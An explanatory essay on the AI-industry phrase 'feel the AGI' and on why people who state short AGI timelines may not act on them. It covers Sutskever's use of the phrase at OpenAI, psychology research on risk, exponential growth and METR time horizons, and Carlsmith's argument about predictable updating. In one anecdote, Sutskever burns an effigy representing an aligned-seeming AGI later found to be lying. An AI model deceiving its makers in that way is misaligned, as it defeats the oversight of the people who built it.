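# "Feel the AGI" and the gap between felt and abstract belief inside AI companies

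## What does "feel the AGI" mean, and where did the phrase come from?

"Feel the AGI" is a catchphrase in the AI industry. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Someone who feels it expects it as a real and near event, not only as the conclusion of an argument. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, made the phrase a refrain at the company around the time it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Others have since used it to warn colleagues, to sell a model and to mock the idea.

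An economist who doesn't "feel the AGI" might still put the chance of AGI within three years at 70 percent, and she could defend the figure because she follows the test results and knows how fast they have risen. Yet she might also be designing a ten-year study of careers in call centres, with a proposal that assumes software will get a little better each year. If a friend pointed out the clash, she would agree at once, but it hadn't occurred to her. In *What is the best / most proper definition of "Feeling the AGI" there is?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one contributor described people like this, who agree, when reminded, that transformative AI is probably coming, but go on making plans and publishing papers that assume it isn't.

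Her 70 percent is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Her three years are part of her timeline, her estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. People in the field call a timeline short when it runs to a few years at most. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, describes how "timeline" spread through the industry as people worried about AI safety took jobs at the labs, the companies that train the most capable models. They also brought "p(doom)", a person's probability that AGI will end in catastrophe. People with similar timelines can have completely different p(doom)s. Hao writes of two camps in and around OpenAI, the Doomers, who wanted to slow AI down, and the Boomers, who wanted to build it as fast as possible. Both treated AGI as more or less inevitable. Feeling the AGI is about a person's timeline,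 and their other beliefs determine whether they feel dread or delight.

The economist at dinner has an abstract belief, which is a level of confidence she can state and defend by argument. She lacks the matching felt belief, an expectation that shows in what a person finds vivid, what moves them, and what they take for granted when they act. The gap is the difference between one person's abstract belief and felt belief about the same event.

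Suppose the ten-year study would be worth 10 to her if the labour market stays recognisable and 2 if AGI upends it, while a quick two-year study would be worth 6 either way. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. If her credence in AGI is *p*, the long study's expected value is 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*, which is below 6 when *p* is above 0.5. At her stated credence of 0.7 it is 4.4, so she should drop the long study. By carrying on, she acts like someone whose credence is under 0.5.

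But that inference depends on the numbers chosen. If the quick study is also worth only 2 after AGI, the long study is the better choice at every credence below 100 percent. Someone who thinks that none of her work will matter once AGI arrives can sensibly plan for the 30 percent of futures in which it does matter, and her plans will look the same as those of someone who has forgotten about AGI. Unchanged plans show a gap only if the person had a better plan available and would have chosen it on reflection.

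### What exactly people are supposed to feel

Two people can both "feel the AGI" while expecting different things. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* traces the term "AGI" from the researcher Ben Goertzel, who convened the first AGI conference, to a 2011 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky endorsed it as the emerging name for "real" AI. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever explained the term as a reaction to narrow AI. He recalled that critics dismissed chess programs as narrow because a machine that beat Kasparov could do nothing else, so researchers began asking for a general one.

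People still disagree about how general a system must be to count as AGI. OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as reproduced from a recruiting event in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Girl Geek Dinner 2022* (2022). The *Columbia Journalism Review*, in a piece on press coverage of AGI (CJR (2025)), took the term to mean a system that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task. This is stricter in one respect, because a system with a single lasting weakness would not qualify. Sutskever told Patel that a human being is not an AGI by the usual standard either, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning on the job. He prefers to picture a very bright fifteen-year-old who could go on to become a programmer or a doctor.

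Superintelligence, a stage beyond AGI, is AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. Some people expect it to follow soon after AGI because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. Someone who expects that sequence and someone who expects a competent office assistant may give the same date for "AGI", but they would probably feel differently about it.

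### Picturing it, being moved by it, acting on it

The word "feel" is also ambiguous. It can mean a vivid expectation, an emotion or a readiness to act, and the contributors to the LessWrong thread split roughly along these lines.

One contributor's test is how vividly you imagine AGI. He wrote that you are feeling the AGI if you imagine trillions of brilliant autonomous agents covering the Earth with robot factories and solar cells, but not if you imagine a better version of the chatbot Claude and some redundancies in call centres. He also ruled out any economist who forecasts that AGI will add less than 50 percentage points to economic growth. The test is lively but makes a bad definition, because it judges a state of mind by whether someone holds a particular view. An economist who had pictured AGI in detail for years, and had concluded that slow construction and slow regulators would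 hold growth to 10 percent, would fail it. The contributor partly concedes this when he calls feeling the AGI a low bar and says that many who clear it are still wrong about what follows.

The contributor who described the forgetful planners meant something closer to readiness. In his account, a person who feels the AGI remembers it unprompted whenever it is relevant, such as when making almost any twenty-year plan. Of all the answers, this one fits felt belief best, and an observer can at least try to check it. In a household, this readiness might change which degree someone chooses. At a lab, the same readiness could lead someone to support pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, or to work through the weekend to reach AGI first.

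Emotion can be independent of both. Hao told Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, about interviewees whose voices shook with the strength of their belief in AGI. A shaking voice is good evidence of emotion but poor evidence of anything else, since people can be frightened or elated for an evening without changing their plans. An actuary, by contrast, could redesign a pension scheme around AGI without feeling any emotion. Another contributor to the thread saw no conflict between feeling and thinking. He had worked carefully on his timeline and also felt the AGI, and he argued that a well-founded conclusion that much will change within a few years deserves a reaction.

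He was answering someone who uses the phrase as an insult. In that usage, a person who feels the AGI has picked up a short timeline from the people around him through what economists call an information cascade, in which each person takes the others' confidence as evidence and nobody checks the original grounds. "Feeling" then describes where a belief came from rather than how strongly someone holds it. The worry is fair. CJR quotes the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein saying in March 2025 that "person after person" from the labs and from government had been telling him that AGI was really about to happen. Such testimony is strong evidence if the witnesses have each seen something different, but much weaker if they have mostly been talking to one another. But a belief picked up from others can be as vivid as a reasoned one, so people can't tell from its vividness which kind they hold.

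### Sutskever's refrain

The public learned of the phrase in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's article in *The Atlantic*, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, cited three employees who had worked with Sutskever and reported that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He constantly repeated "Feel the AGI" and led the staff in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, held in a San Francisco science museum. Employees made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for the office chat. The article drew on research for a book Hao was then writing (Willison, 2023).

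The people at that party had joined a company whose stated mission was to build AGI, so Sutskever was asking them to hold on to something they had already agreed to, much as a congregation does when it recites a creed. The emoji suggests that they took up the phrase with affection, and perhaps with a little irony. We can't tell from the chant how many of them felt anything, because people at parties often chant just because others are chanting.

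Hao writes in her book that Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at a company retreat. He told his colleagues that it represented a good and aligned AGI (one that does what its makers intend) that OpenAI had built and then discovered to be lying, and that OpenAI's duty was to destroy it. He repeated the ceremony at a later retreat. *The Atlantic* had already described an effigy in 2023, citing two people "familiar with the event", who may not have been there. Unlike his call for reverence at the party, the burning rehearsed a decision his staff would face if their best work turned out to be dangerous.

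The best-known remark dates from the summer of 2023. According to Noor Al-Sibai's retelling of Hao's account in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, Sutskever was talking to a group of researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, and that going in would be optional. That researcher told Hao the story, and two other people confirmed that Sutskever had spoken of a bunker. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that he thought the scientists who made AGI would need protection because governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered their request for comment, which they sent outside working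 hours.

In that first sentence, Sutskever took for granted that AGI was coming and that a bunker would be wise. The researcher's surprise shows that at least one colleague, who worked on the same models every day, did not. The remark is about as clear evidence of felt belief as a secondhand report can offer. It is weaker evidence of readiness to act, since talk of a bunker commits no one to anything, and real readiness would show up as a site and a budget. The same researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that AGI would bring about a literal "rapture". That description is coloured by the researcher's opinion of Sutskever, but people tend to repeat it as though he had said it himself.

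Sutskever did act that autumn. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes Hao's report that he told three board members he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board had other complaints, including that Altman had not been forthcoming with it, so Sutskever's expectations about AGI were not the only reason for the dismissal. Altman was back within a week. Outsiders then made up their own joke, "What did Ilya see?" The investor Marc Andreessen posted it on November 24, and Fortune (2024) was still calling it a common refrain the following May. The joke implies that anyone so agitated must have seen some secret result. But Sutskever had been chanting for at least a year by then, and an ordinary belief about where the research was heading would explain his behaviour just as well.

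### From instruction to advertisement

Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 in protest at the company's safety priorities. He ended his explanation on X by telling OpenAI's staff to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravitas their work called for. Fortune (2024) reported the message the same day. This is the only early use of the phrase that doesn't rely on someone's recollection, because Leike wrote it himself in public.

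"Learn to" is new, and it implies that many employees did not feel it yet. The workforce had changed since the party. Hundreds of people had joined after the launch of ChatGPT, often from product, sales and marketing (Fortune, 2024), whereas earlier staff had mostly come from AI research or safety. Leike wanted a change of culture, and he seems to have assumed that people who took AGI seriously would become more careful. Altman replied "He's right" and promised that the company would do more, according to Fast Company Middle East, though anyone could agree with Leike in public without feeling the AGI. The article also asked what had become of the computing power OpenAI had pledged to safety research.

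Altman used the phrase differently in February 2025. Shortly before OpenAI released a model called GPT-4.5, he wrote on X that trying it had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for "high-taste testers" than he had expected. The testers were unnamed people with early access, and Altman was selling the product. Sutskever and Leike had been talking about a future event, while Altman meant an impression that a customer could have that week by opening the app. When the model came out, he encouraged people to try it on the basis of a feeling rather than a measurement. He told users that it would not crush benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and that it had a kind of magic he had not felt before.

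The phrase reached general readers in March 2025, when the technology columnist Kevin Roose published a New York Times piece that circulated under two titles, *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.* and *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* (2025). Despite the first title, Roose lays out abstract beliefs that a reader can dispute, in a series of sentences beginning "I believe." He writes that AI already surpasses people in a number of domains, that it gets better every day, and that one or more companies will probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027, if not sooner. He was predicting an announcement, and he expected the debate over whether it was "real" AGI to matter little. He asked readers to prepare, which puts him closer to Leike than to Altman, though Roose was addressing the general public.

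After the phrase appeared in a newspaper headline, a critic used it too. A long feature in *MIT Technology Review* that autumn opens with the words "Are you feeling it?" Its author, a reporter who has covered the subject for more than a decade, thinks that AGI resembles a conspiracy theory. He distinguishes belief in AGI from ordinary product hype because computers and the internet existed while salesmen were overselling them, and AGI does not. His objection counts against the reverence at the holiday party, but it has less force against Roose, because anyone can check Roose's claims about present systems and company announcements.

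In 2022, Sutskever had treated feeling the AGI as something a leader could call up in a crowd by chanting. By November 2025 he had left OpenAI, founded his own company and lengthened his timeline, and he twice told Patel that "it's very hard to feel the AGI." He compared it to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail, who can talk about it but then comes back to a present in which it isn't so. Most people who work on AI can't imagine AGI either, he said, because it is too unlike what they see from day to day. This is one man's judgement of his peers and isn't based on a survey, though few people have spent longer trying to produce the feeling in others.

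By 2026 the joke had become mainstream. The novelist Robin Sloan began the year with a newsletter called *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, a reference to an old song about the end of the world. He joked about which company's model had got there first, but wrote that generality had arrived and people could move on to new questions. He called the declaration both strategic and sincere. Leike had wanted gravitas, but Sloan invites his readers to take the arrival of AGI lightly and look around.

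A month later, Matteo Wong used the phrase in the title of an article in *The Atlantic*, *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (2026). Less than two years earlier, the heads of the leading companies had given similar forecasts, all for the late 2020s. Now, *The Atlantic* reported, some expected powerful systems by the end of 2026, while others thought they would take a decade or more. Altman said in passing that AGI "kind of went whooshing by", which is close to the announcement Roose had predicted. On that view, AGI has already arrived and the next thing to anticipate is superintelligence.

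## Why can someone accept that AGI is near and not feel it?

Long before OpenAI existed, psychologists studied people who accept that a danger is real without feeling it, in research on floods, electric shocks, gambles and climate change. Their results suggest four reasons why an economist who sees a 70 percent chance that AGI is near might go on planning a ten-year study. Nearly all of this research is about risks, and much of it measures fear, or choices over a few dollars. Applying it to the expectation that machines will soon become very capable requires extrapolation, more for some explanations than for others. The economist may also never have believed the 70 percent figure.

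### A remembered flood and a described one

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed that people respond to a risk in two ways at once. They assess it, mostly by how likely and how bad it is, and they react to it emotionally. The emotional reaction depends on things that barely affect the assessment, such as how easily they can picture the outcome and whether they have experienced anything like it. When the two conflict, the emotion often determines what they do. For example, people with a phobia of lifts usually know that the lift is safe but take the stairs anyway.

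The oddest evidence is that fear can depend very little on probability. In a series of experiments between 1969 and 1975, researchers recorded volunteers' heart rate and sweating during a countdown to a possible painful electric shock. The volunteers' bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated chance of getting it made no difference unless it was zero. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a similar pattern when they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. As the chance of losing $20 rose from 1 to 99 percent, the amount rose from $1 to $18. For an electric shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. Loewenstein and his coauthors think that people react to a mental picture of the shock, which looks the same whatever the odds.

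Part of this work did not replicate. In another experiment from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), 40 people chose between an imaginary kiss from a favourite film star and an imaginary $50. When the prize was only 1 percent likely, 70 percent preferred the kiss, against 35 percent when it was certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people, and 47 percent preferred the kiss when it was unlikely, against 51 percent when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. The replication did not retest the shock prices, and the countdown experiments measured physical reactions rather than choices, so this result does not refute the idea. But the shock prices come from the same two researchers and deserve less trust than they used to get. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić et al., 2021) confirmed a related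 finding in two large studies. People who learn that a technology is riskier also judge it less useful, as one would expect if both judgments draw on a single feeling about it.

Insurance purchases give better evidence of a gap between belief and feeling. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to buy cover. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Howard Kunreuther and others in which this effect remained after the researchers controlled for people's expectations. If two households gave the same odds of a future flood, the one that remembered a flood would still be more likely to insure. The survey can't rule out every other difference between the households, but it does compare people with the same stated belief.

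Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used the same reasoning to explain why global warming did not yet frighten the American public. Most people knew of it only through statistics, which she thinks cause much less concern than personal experience does. In her account, climate scientists worried more partly because some had seen the Arctic change and partly because they were trained to trust models' output. She also notes that reports of "mad cow disease" alarm people more than reports that use its scientific name. "AGI" is more like the scientific name, because it is an abbreviation that calls up no particular picture.

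The vividness explanation applies quite well to AGI. Nobody has lived through AGI, so nobody has a memory of it like the flooded household's, and even a researcher who uses AI all day has experienced only something weaker. The results on probability fit less well. If any chance above zero is enough to set off the feeling, then someone who gives near-term AGI a 5 percent chance should feel roughly what someone at 70 percent feels. In that case, low credence can't explain why the feeling is absent, but the lack of a mental picture could. Supplying that picture would have a drawback, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely than it is.

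### What a thousand ordinary days teach

Experience can also mislead people about odds they would handle differently on paper. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa a set of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked, seeing one sample outcome each time, before choosing which one to play for real money.

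In one problem, students chose between a 2.5 percent chance of 32 points and a 25 percent chance of 3 points. The first gamble is worth slightly more on average, 0.8 points against 0.75. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent chose it, compared with 12 percent of those who pressed the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction you would expect if the button-pressers gave rare outcomes too little weight, although one was small enough to be chance.

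Hertwig and colleagues found two reasons. The students stopped early, after a median of 15 presses, and in 78 percent of cases they had seen the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. They also gave more weight to recent outcomes. Outcomes from the second half of their presses predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the small samples might explain the whole effect. A student who never saw a 32 didn't know it was there, so she wasn't giving it too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. If Fox and Hadar are right, we learn little from the experiment about the economist, who already knows the forecasts. But if people also give recent outcomes too much weight, she could state the probability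 correctly and still act as though it were lower.

Suppose an AI company employee thinks AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving within three years, and is equally likely to arrive on any day if it hasn't already. The daily chance *h* then has to satisfy (1 − *h*)^1095 = 0.3, which makes *h* about 0.0011, or one in 900. On any given day, she will almost certainly not see AGI arrive, and neither will a colleague who puts the three-year chance at 1 percent. Someone whose expectations follow the last few weeks would therefore expect another day without AGI, whichever estimate they accept.

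One important difference is that the odds behind a button in Haifa never changed, so each press was evidence about the next. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and its odds presumably rise as the models improve, so a quiet year is weak evidence about the year after. People inside the labs also see a series of new models do things the previous ones couldn't, which the economist may not see. Weber notes that a rare event has too much influence just after it happens, for the same reason that it has too little the rest of the time. If so, a researcher's sense that AGI is close should jump after a striking result and then fade.

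### Far-off events lose their detail

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people picture distant events in outline and near ones in detail. Weber gives the example of an invitation to present a paper at a conference, which is an abstract commitment two years ahead but a trip with a suitcase and an unfinished talk on the Friday before. In a 2002 experiment that Liberman and Trope ran with Michael Sagristano, people sorted objects into groups for an occasion such as a camping trip. Those who imagined the trip months away used fewer, broader groups than those who imagined it that weekend.

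Sorting objects measures how people think, and its link to what they feel is harder to support. Weber links the two almost by definition, because in her account an abstract picture lacks the concrete associations that come with emotion. She says only that the difference between abstract and concrete pictures "may well lie at the root" of familiar failures of self-control, such as putting off an unpleasant task. Her guess is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence on floods and buttons.

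Another of Weber's findings may more directly explain how a person could forget about AGI while planning. She and Eric Johnson propose that people deciding whether to wait for something first think of reasons to have it now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. Weber and her colleagues tested this by asking people to list the reasons for waiting first, and found that this made them far less impatient. Similarly, the economist who starts her proposal by listing what a ten-year study could reveal may then find it harder to consider that call centres may not exist in ten years. If so, a funder could help by asking about AGI at the top of the form.

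Distance in time doesn't easily explain the gap for people with short timelines, though, because three years isn't very long. Plenty of people have strong feelings about a child starting school in three years. In Trope and Liberman's 2010 review of their theory, an event can also be distant because it is far away in space, happens to someone else or is hypothetical. AGI can seem hypothetical even to someone who expects it soon. If time is the obstacle, the feeling should grow as the expected date approaches, except in people who keep pushing the date back, whereas if the obstacle is that AGI seems hypothetical, the date could arrive without much change in feeling.

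### Growth that bends too little

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed in 1975 that people are bad at continuing such a series by eye. A follow-up, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), gives an example of the task. An index is 3 in 1971, 7 in 1972, 20 in 1973, 55 in 1974 and 148 in 1975, and people have to predict its value in 1980. The best answer is 22,026, because the index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, but most people find that answer hard to believe.

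*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) summarizes the pattern of errors in these experiments. If the true series multiplies by e^b in each period, people continue it as though it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. For the index above, *b* is 1, so someone with α at 1 and β at 0.2 multiplies by about 1.22 each year and arrives at roughly 400 for 1980, less than 2 percent of the right answer. People do extrapolate a curve, rather than the straight line that writers on the subject often describe, but their curve rises far too slowly. Giving them more data points doesn't help, as the paper's title states.

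How growth is presented affects how badly people misjudge it. The error is considerably smaller when the series runs downwards, although even then only about a quarter of people working from numbers got it right. During the coronavirus pandemic, *Intuition and exponential growth* tested two descriptions of nearly identical outbreaks, one growing by 26 percent a day and the other doubling every three days. The median guess was 15,000 cases with the daily rate and 256,000 with the doubling time, when the true figure was close to a million in both. Knowing about the problem seems to help less than using doubling times. In a similar experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80 percent of the people who had to guess case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then did so themselves.

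Staff at AI labs are more numerate than most people, but that may not protect them from exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. A review protocol, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, cites studies that found the bias in people with an advanced education in mathematics. Professional modellers may have it too. In mid-March 2020, Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed 18 American experts on infectious disease, whose combined forecast gave an 80 percent chance that the country would report between 10,500 and 81,500 COVID-19 cases by March 29. The actual number was 139,061, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The experts also had to guess how quickly testing would expand, so their error was not purely a failure to anticipate exponential growth.

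AI has its own well-known curve, the growth in models' "time horizons", which are measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and defines it as the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

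A lab employee might try to picture the horizon a year later. If she draws a straight line through the two points, it rises by 26 hours in 20 months, or 1.3 hours a month. Another 12 months adds 15.6 hours, so the horizon reaches about 43 hours, roughly one working week. If she instead uses the doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.33 times in a year. That multiplies it by about 10, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Someone could quote the doubling time correctly and still plan for a machine with a one-week horizon.

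This is an illustration, not a forecast. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, because METR added much longer ones in between, so the line through them has no exact meaning. The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis and found that the doubling time hardly moved, but that systematic errors in timing the human testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time has also shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically and about 135 that year, compared with roughly 110 now. At the old 210-day rate, 27 hours would become about 90 in a year, which is a third of the higher figure but still twice what the straight line gives.

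A low guess about AI can also come from doubts about the measurements rather than a failure of intuition. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task-length estimates based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI's performance on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that models could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. METR found a similar weakness in its own tests where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. An engineer who expects next year's model to be only somewhat more helpful may know the trend but think it measures the wrong thing.

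Of the four explanations, this one fits lab staff best, because so much of the case for short timelines rests on exponential charts. But it produces a gap between abstract and felt belief only in someone who has worked out 270 and still expects something like 43 when she plans. Someone who has never done the sum just has a mistaken belief, which a calculator would fix. Correcting the mistake can also change attitudes. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people became more supportive of social distancing after their error was corrected, although it is easier to say you support a measure than to follow it.

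Even people who calculate growth for a living can be surprised when the growth rate itself rises. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues build explicit models of AI progress, yet their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) called the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in November "very unexpected". Before then, the group member with the shortest timeline had given even odds that AI would outclass all human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all of them expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They were already working from a growth curve, which turned out not to be steep enough, so their surprise is not a sign of the 1975 error.

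### Perhaps she never believed it

All four explanations depend on the economist believing what she says, but she may be repeating "70 percent" because a lower number sounds uninformed in her circle. In that case she has no gap to explain, because she expects an ordinary future and plans for one. A philosopher who thinks that believing something just is being ready to act on it would go further and say that anyone whose plans never change doesn't believe AGI is near.

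People can understand a danger and still fail to react to it. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks, two of which paid well but carried occasional losses large enough to make them a bad bet. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a risky deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not, and they went back to the risky decks sooner after a loss. They often went bankrupt, although they wanted to win and, by the researchers' account, understood the game thoroughly. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that the brain damage might have impaired more than emotion, and that the patients would have won a game where the risky decks paid better. Healthy people with short timelines are very different from these patients, but the experiment shows that someone can know the rules and not be moved by them. The philosopher Joe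 Carlsmith, who reasons very carefully about AI, has described his gut feelings lagging behind his arguments.

Her plans look the same whether she believes the figure or is only repeating it, so her reaction to a reminder is more informative. If she believes it, she should be bothered when a friend mentions AGI, and should either change the proposal or explain why it is still her best option. If she is only repeating it, she is more likely to agree warmly and change nothing, or to decide only then that AGI won't affect call centres. Someone who believes her figure should also revise it in response to news. Lifland and his colleagues changed theirs within days of METR's estimate and explained why. Someone who has borrowed a figure will tend to change it when her friends change theirs.

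Betting on AGI itself is a poor test of whether someone believes it is near, because she might not expect money to matter afterwards. An interviewer could instead use a nearer event, asking her for a quick guess at METR's longest time horizon a year from now, then giving her the doubling time and a calculator, and then offering her a bet on either side of the answer. Someone who believes the forecast without feeling it might guess 50, calculate 270, and bet close to 270 while admitting that it still seems absurd. Someone who was only repeating what she had heard would do the same arithmetic and bet on 50. A sceptic might also bet on 50 because she thinks the trend will break, but she would have said that before doing the arithmetic.

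A vivid demonstration would further distinguish the two explanations, provided it gave her no new information. She could read a model's test results, agree that they are accurate, and then spend an afternoon watching it do the kind of work she studies. If she then rewrites her proposal and her credence is still 70 percent, she already believed it and the demonstration made her feel it, as a flood does for a household that already knew the odds. If she comes away saying that AGI might really happen, she hadn't believed her 70 percent estimate.

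## Should the gut catch up with the argument before the evidence arrives?

Suppose the economist expects that an afternoon with the model would leave her shaken and lead her to rewrite her proposal, although she would learn nothing she doesn't know today. It then seems odd to wait for the afternoon. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that if people can foresee that AI will get much better, and that they will react strongly when it does, they should react now. His main evidence is his own experience. He was writing about the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, but most of his reasoning also applies to the expectation that AGI is near.

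### A convinced head and an unmoved gut

Carlsmith first heard about the risk from AI at a picnic in 2013, where he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, found the argument strong enough to take seriously, and went to work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but his feelings didn't change to match. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities and a pandemic made him think of hazmat suits, but AI made him think of "nano-bots", which he couldn't picture. He once asked someone in the institute's kitchen how to imagine an AI killing people, and they said "whirling knives". Many of the people he met in the field also accepted the argument but still expected life to go on as normal.

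At the time, Carlsmith took this as a reason to doubt the argument, because gut feelings sometimes register things that reasoning misses. By 2023 he trusted his gut less on this subject, and he explained why with two comparisons. Young men who enlist at the start of a war may say that the trenches will be horrible and that some of their friends will die, but they set out among flags and smiling relatives, and they don't feel it. Similarly, everyone knows that they will die, yet a patient looking at her own scans seems to learn it afresh. In both cases, people's earlier calm was not evidence that they were safe. Carlsmith quotes his friend Katja Grace, who studies AI risk: "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world."

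The soldier is a better comparison than the patient because the patient has received news. She used to know only that she would die someday, and now she knows she will die within months. Someone who moves from "AGI someday" to "AGI in two years" has also received news and is right to feel a jolt. Carlsmith's complaint is about people who had already accepted that AGI was two years away.

His examples from his own use of AI are the most relevant to felt expectation, because they concern what machines can do. He had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory about why they might stall, but part of him was still surprised when he tried one of the new models. He had talked to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never pictured talking to a cleverer Siri. In April 2023 a group of researchers described 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's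 Day party. Reading about them, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming and he had agreed. He already had the information but had not used it, and a friend of his calls spotting this "noticing your non-confusion".

### The GPT-6 example

To say exactly what is wrong with such a surprise, Carlsmith turns to probability theory. A Bayesian is someone who revises her credences by its rules. Say that she will soon learn whether some event E has happened. Her credence in a claim A must then satisfy

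P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E).

Her credence in A will be P(A given E) if E happens and P(A given not E) if it doesn't. Her credence today therefore equals the average of the two credences she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks it 80 percent likely that GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023, will turn out to be "scary smart". If it does, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it doesn't, at 10 percent. She should therefore already put the chance at 42 percent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10).

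She can predict that this number will probably go up, because there is an 80 percent chance that it will rise from 42 to 50. It would still be a mistake to move to 50 today, because there is a 20 percent chance that it will fall to 10. The rise would be 8 points and the fall 32, and since 0.8 × 8 and 0.2 × 32 are both 6.4, the expected change is zero. Carlsmith points out that a good Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of her next update, although people sometimes say she never can. For example, someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election should be 99 percent sure that the morning paper will make her surer.

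Now suppose she answers from her gut. GPT-6 is years away and she feels no alarm, so she guesses 20 percent if it is scary smart and 10 percent if it isn't, for a weighted average of 18 percent. When the model arrives, she is frightened and raises her estimate to 50 percent. Carlsmith uses a bet to show the problem. She agrees today that if GPT-6 proves scary smart, she will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She expects to value the ticket at $20 by then, so she expects a $10 profit. But when the model arrives, she values the ticket at $50 and still has to sell it for $30. Carlsmith admits that nobody could collect on this ticket, but the same thing could happen with a bet on next year's test scores.

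He had made a mistake of this kind himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Dividing the first number by the second gives about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. He had in effect predicted that, faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel 92 percent sure that everything would be fine. When he imagined this, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

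### How far a credence can climb

The averaging rule also limits the chance of a large rise. Let *p* be her credence today, and let *q* be the chance that it ever reaches *k* times *p*. Suppose she stops the inquiry the first time her credence gets there, or lets it run to the end if it never does. Each step leaves the average unchanged, so her average credence when the inquiry stops is still *p*. She stops at *kp* or higher in a fraction *q* of cases and at zero or higher in the rest, so the average is at least *q* × *kp*. Since the average equals *p*, *q* can be at most 1/*k*. The mathematician Jean Ville proved a general version of this in 1939.

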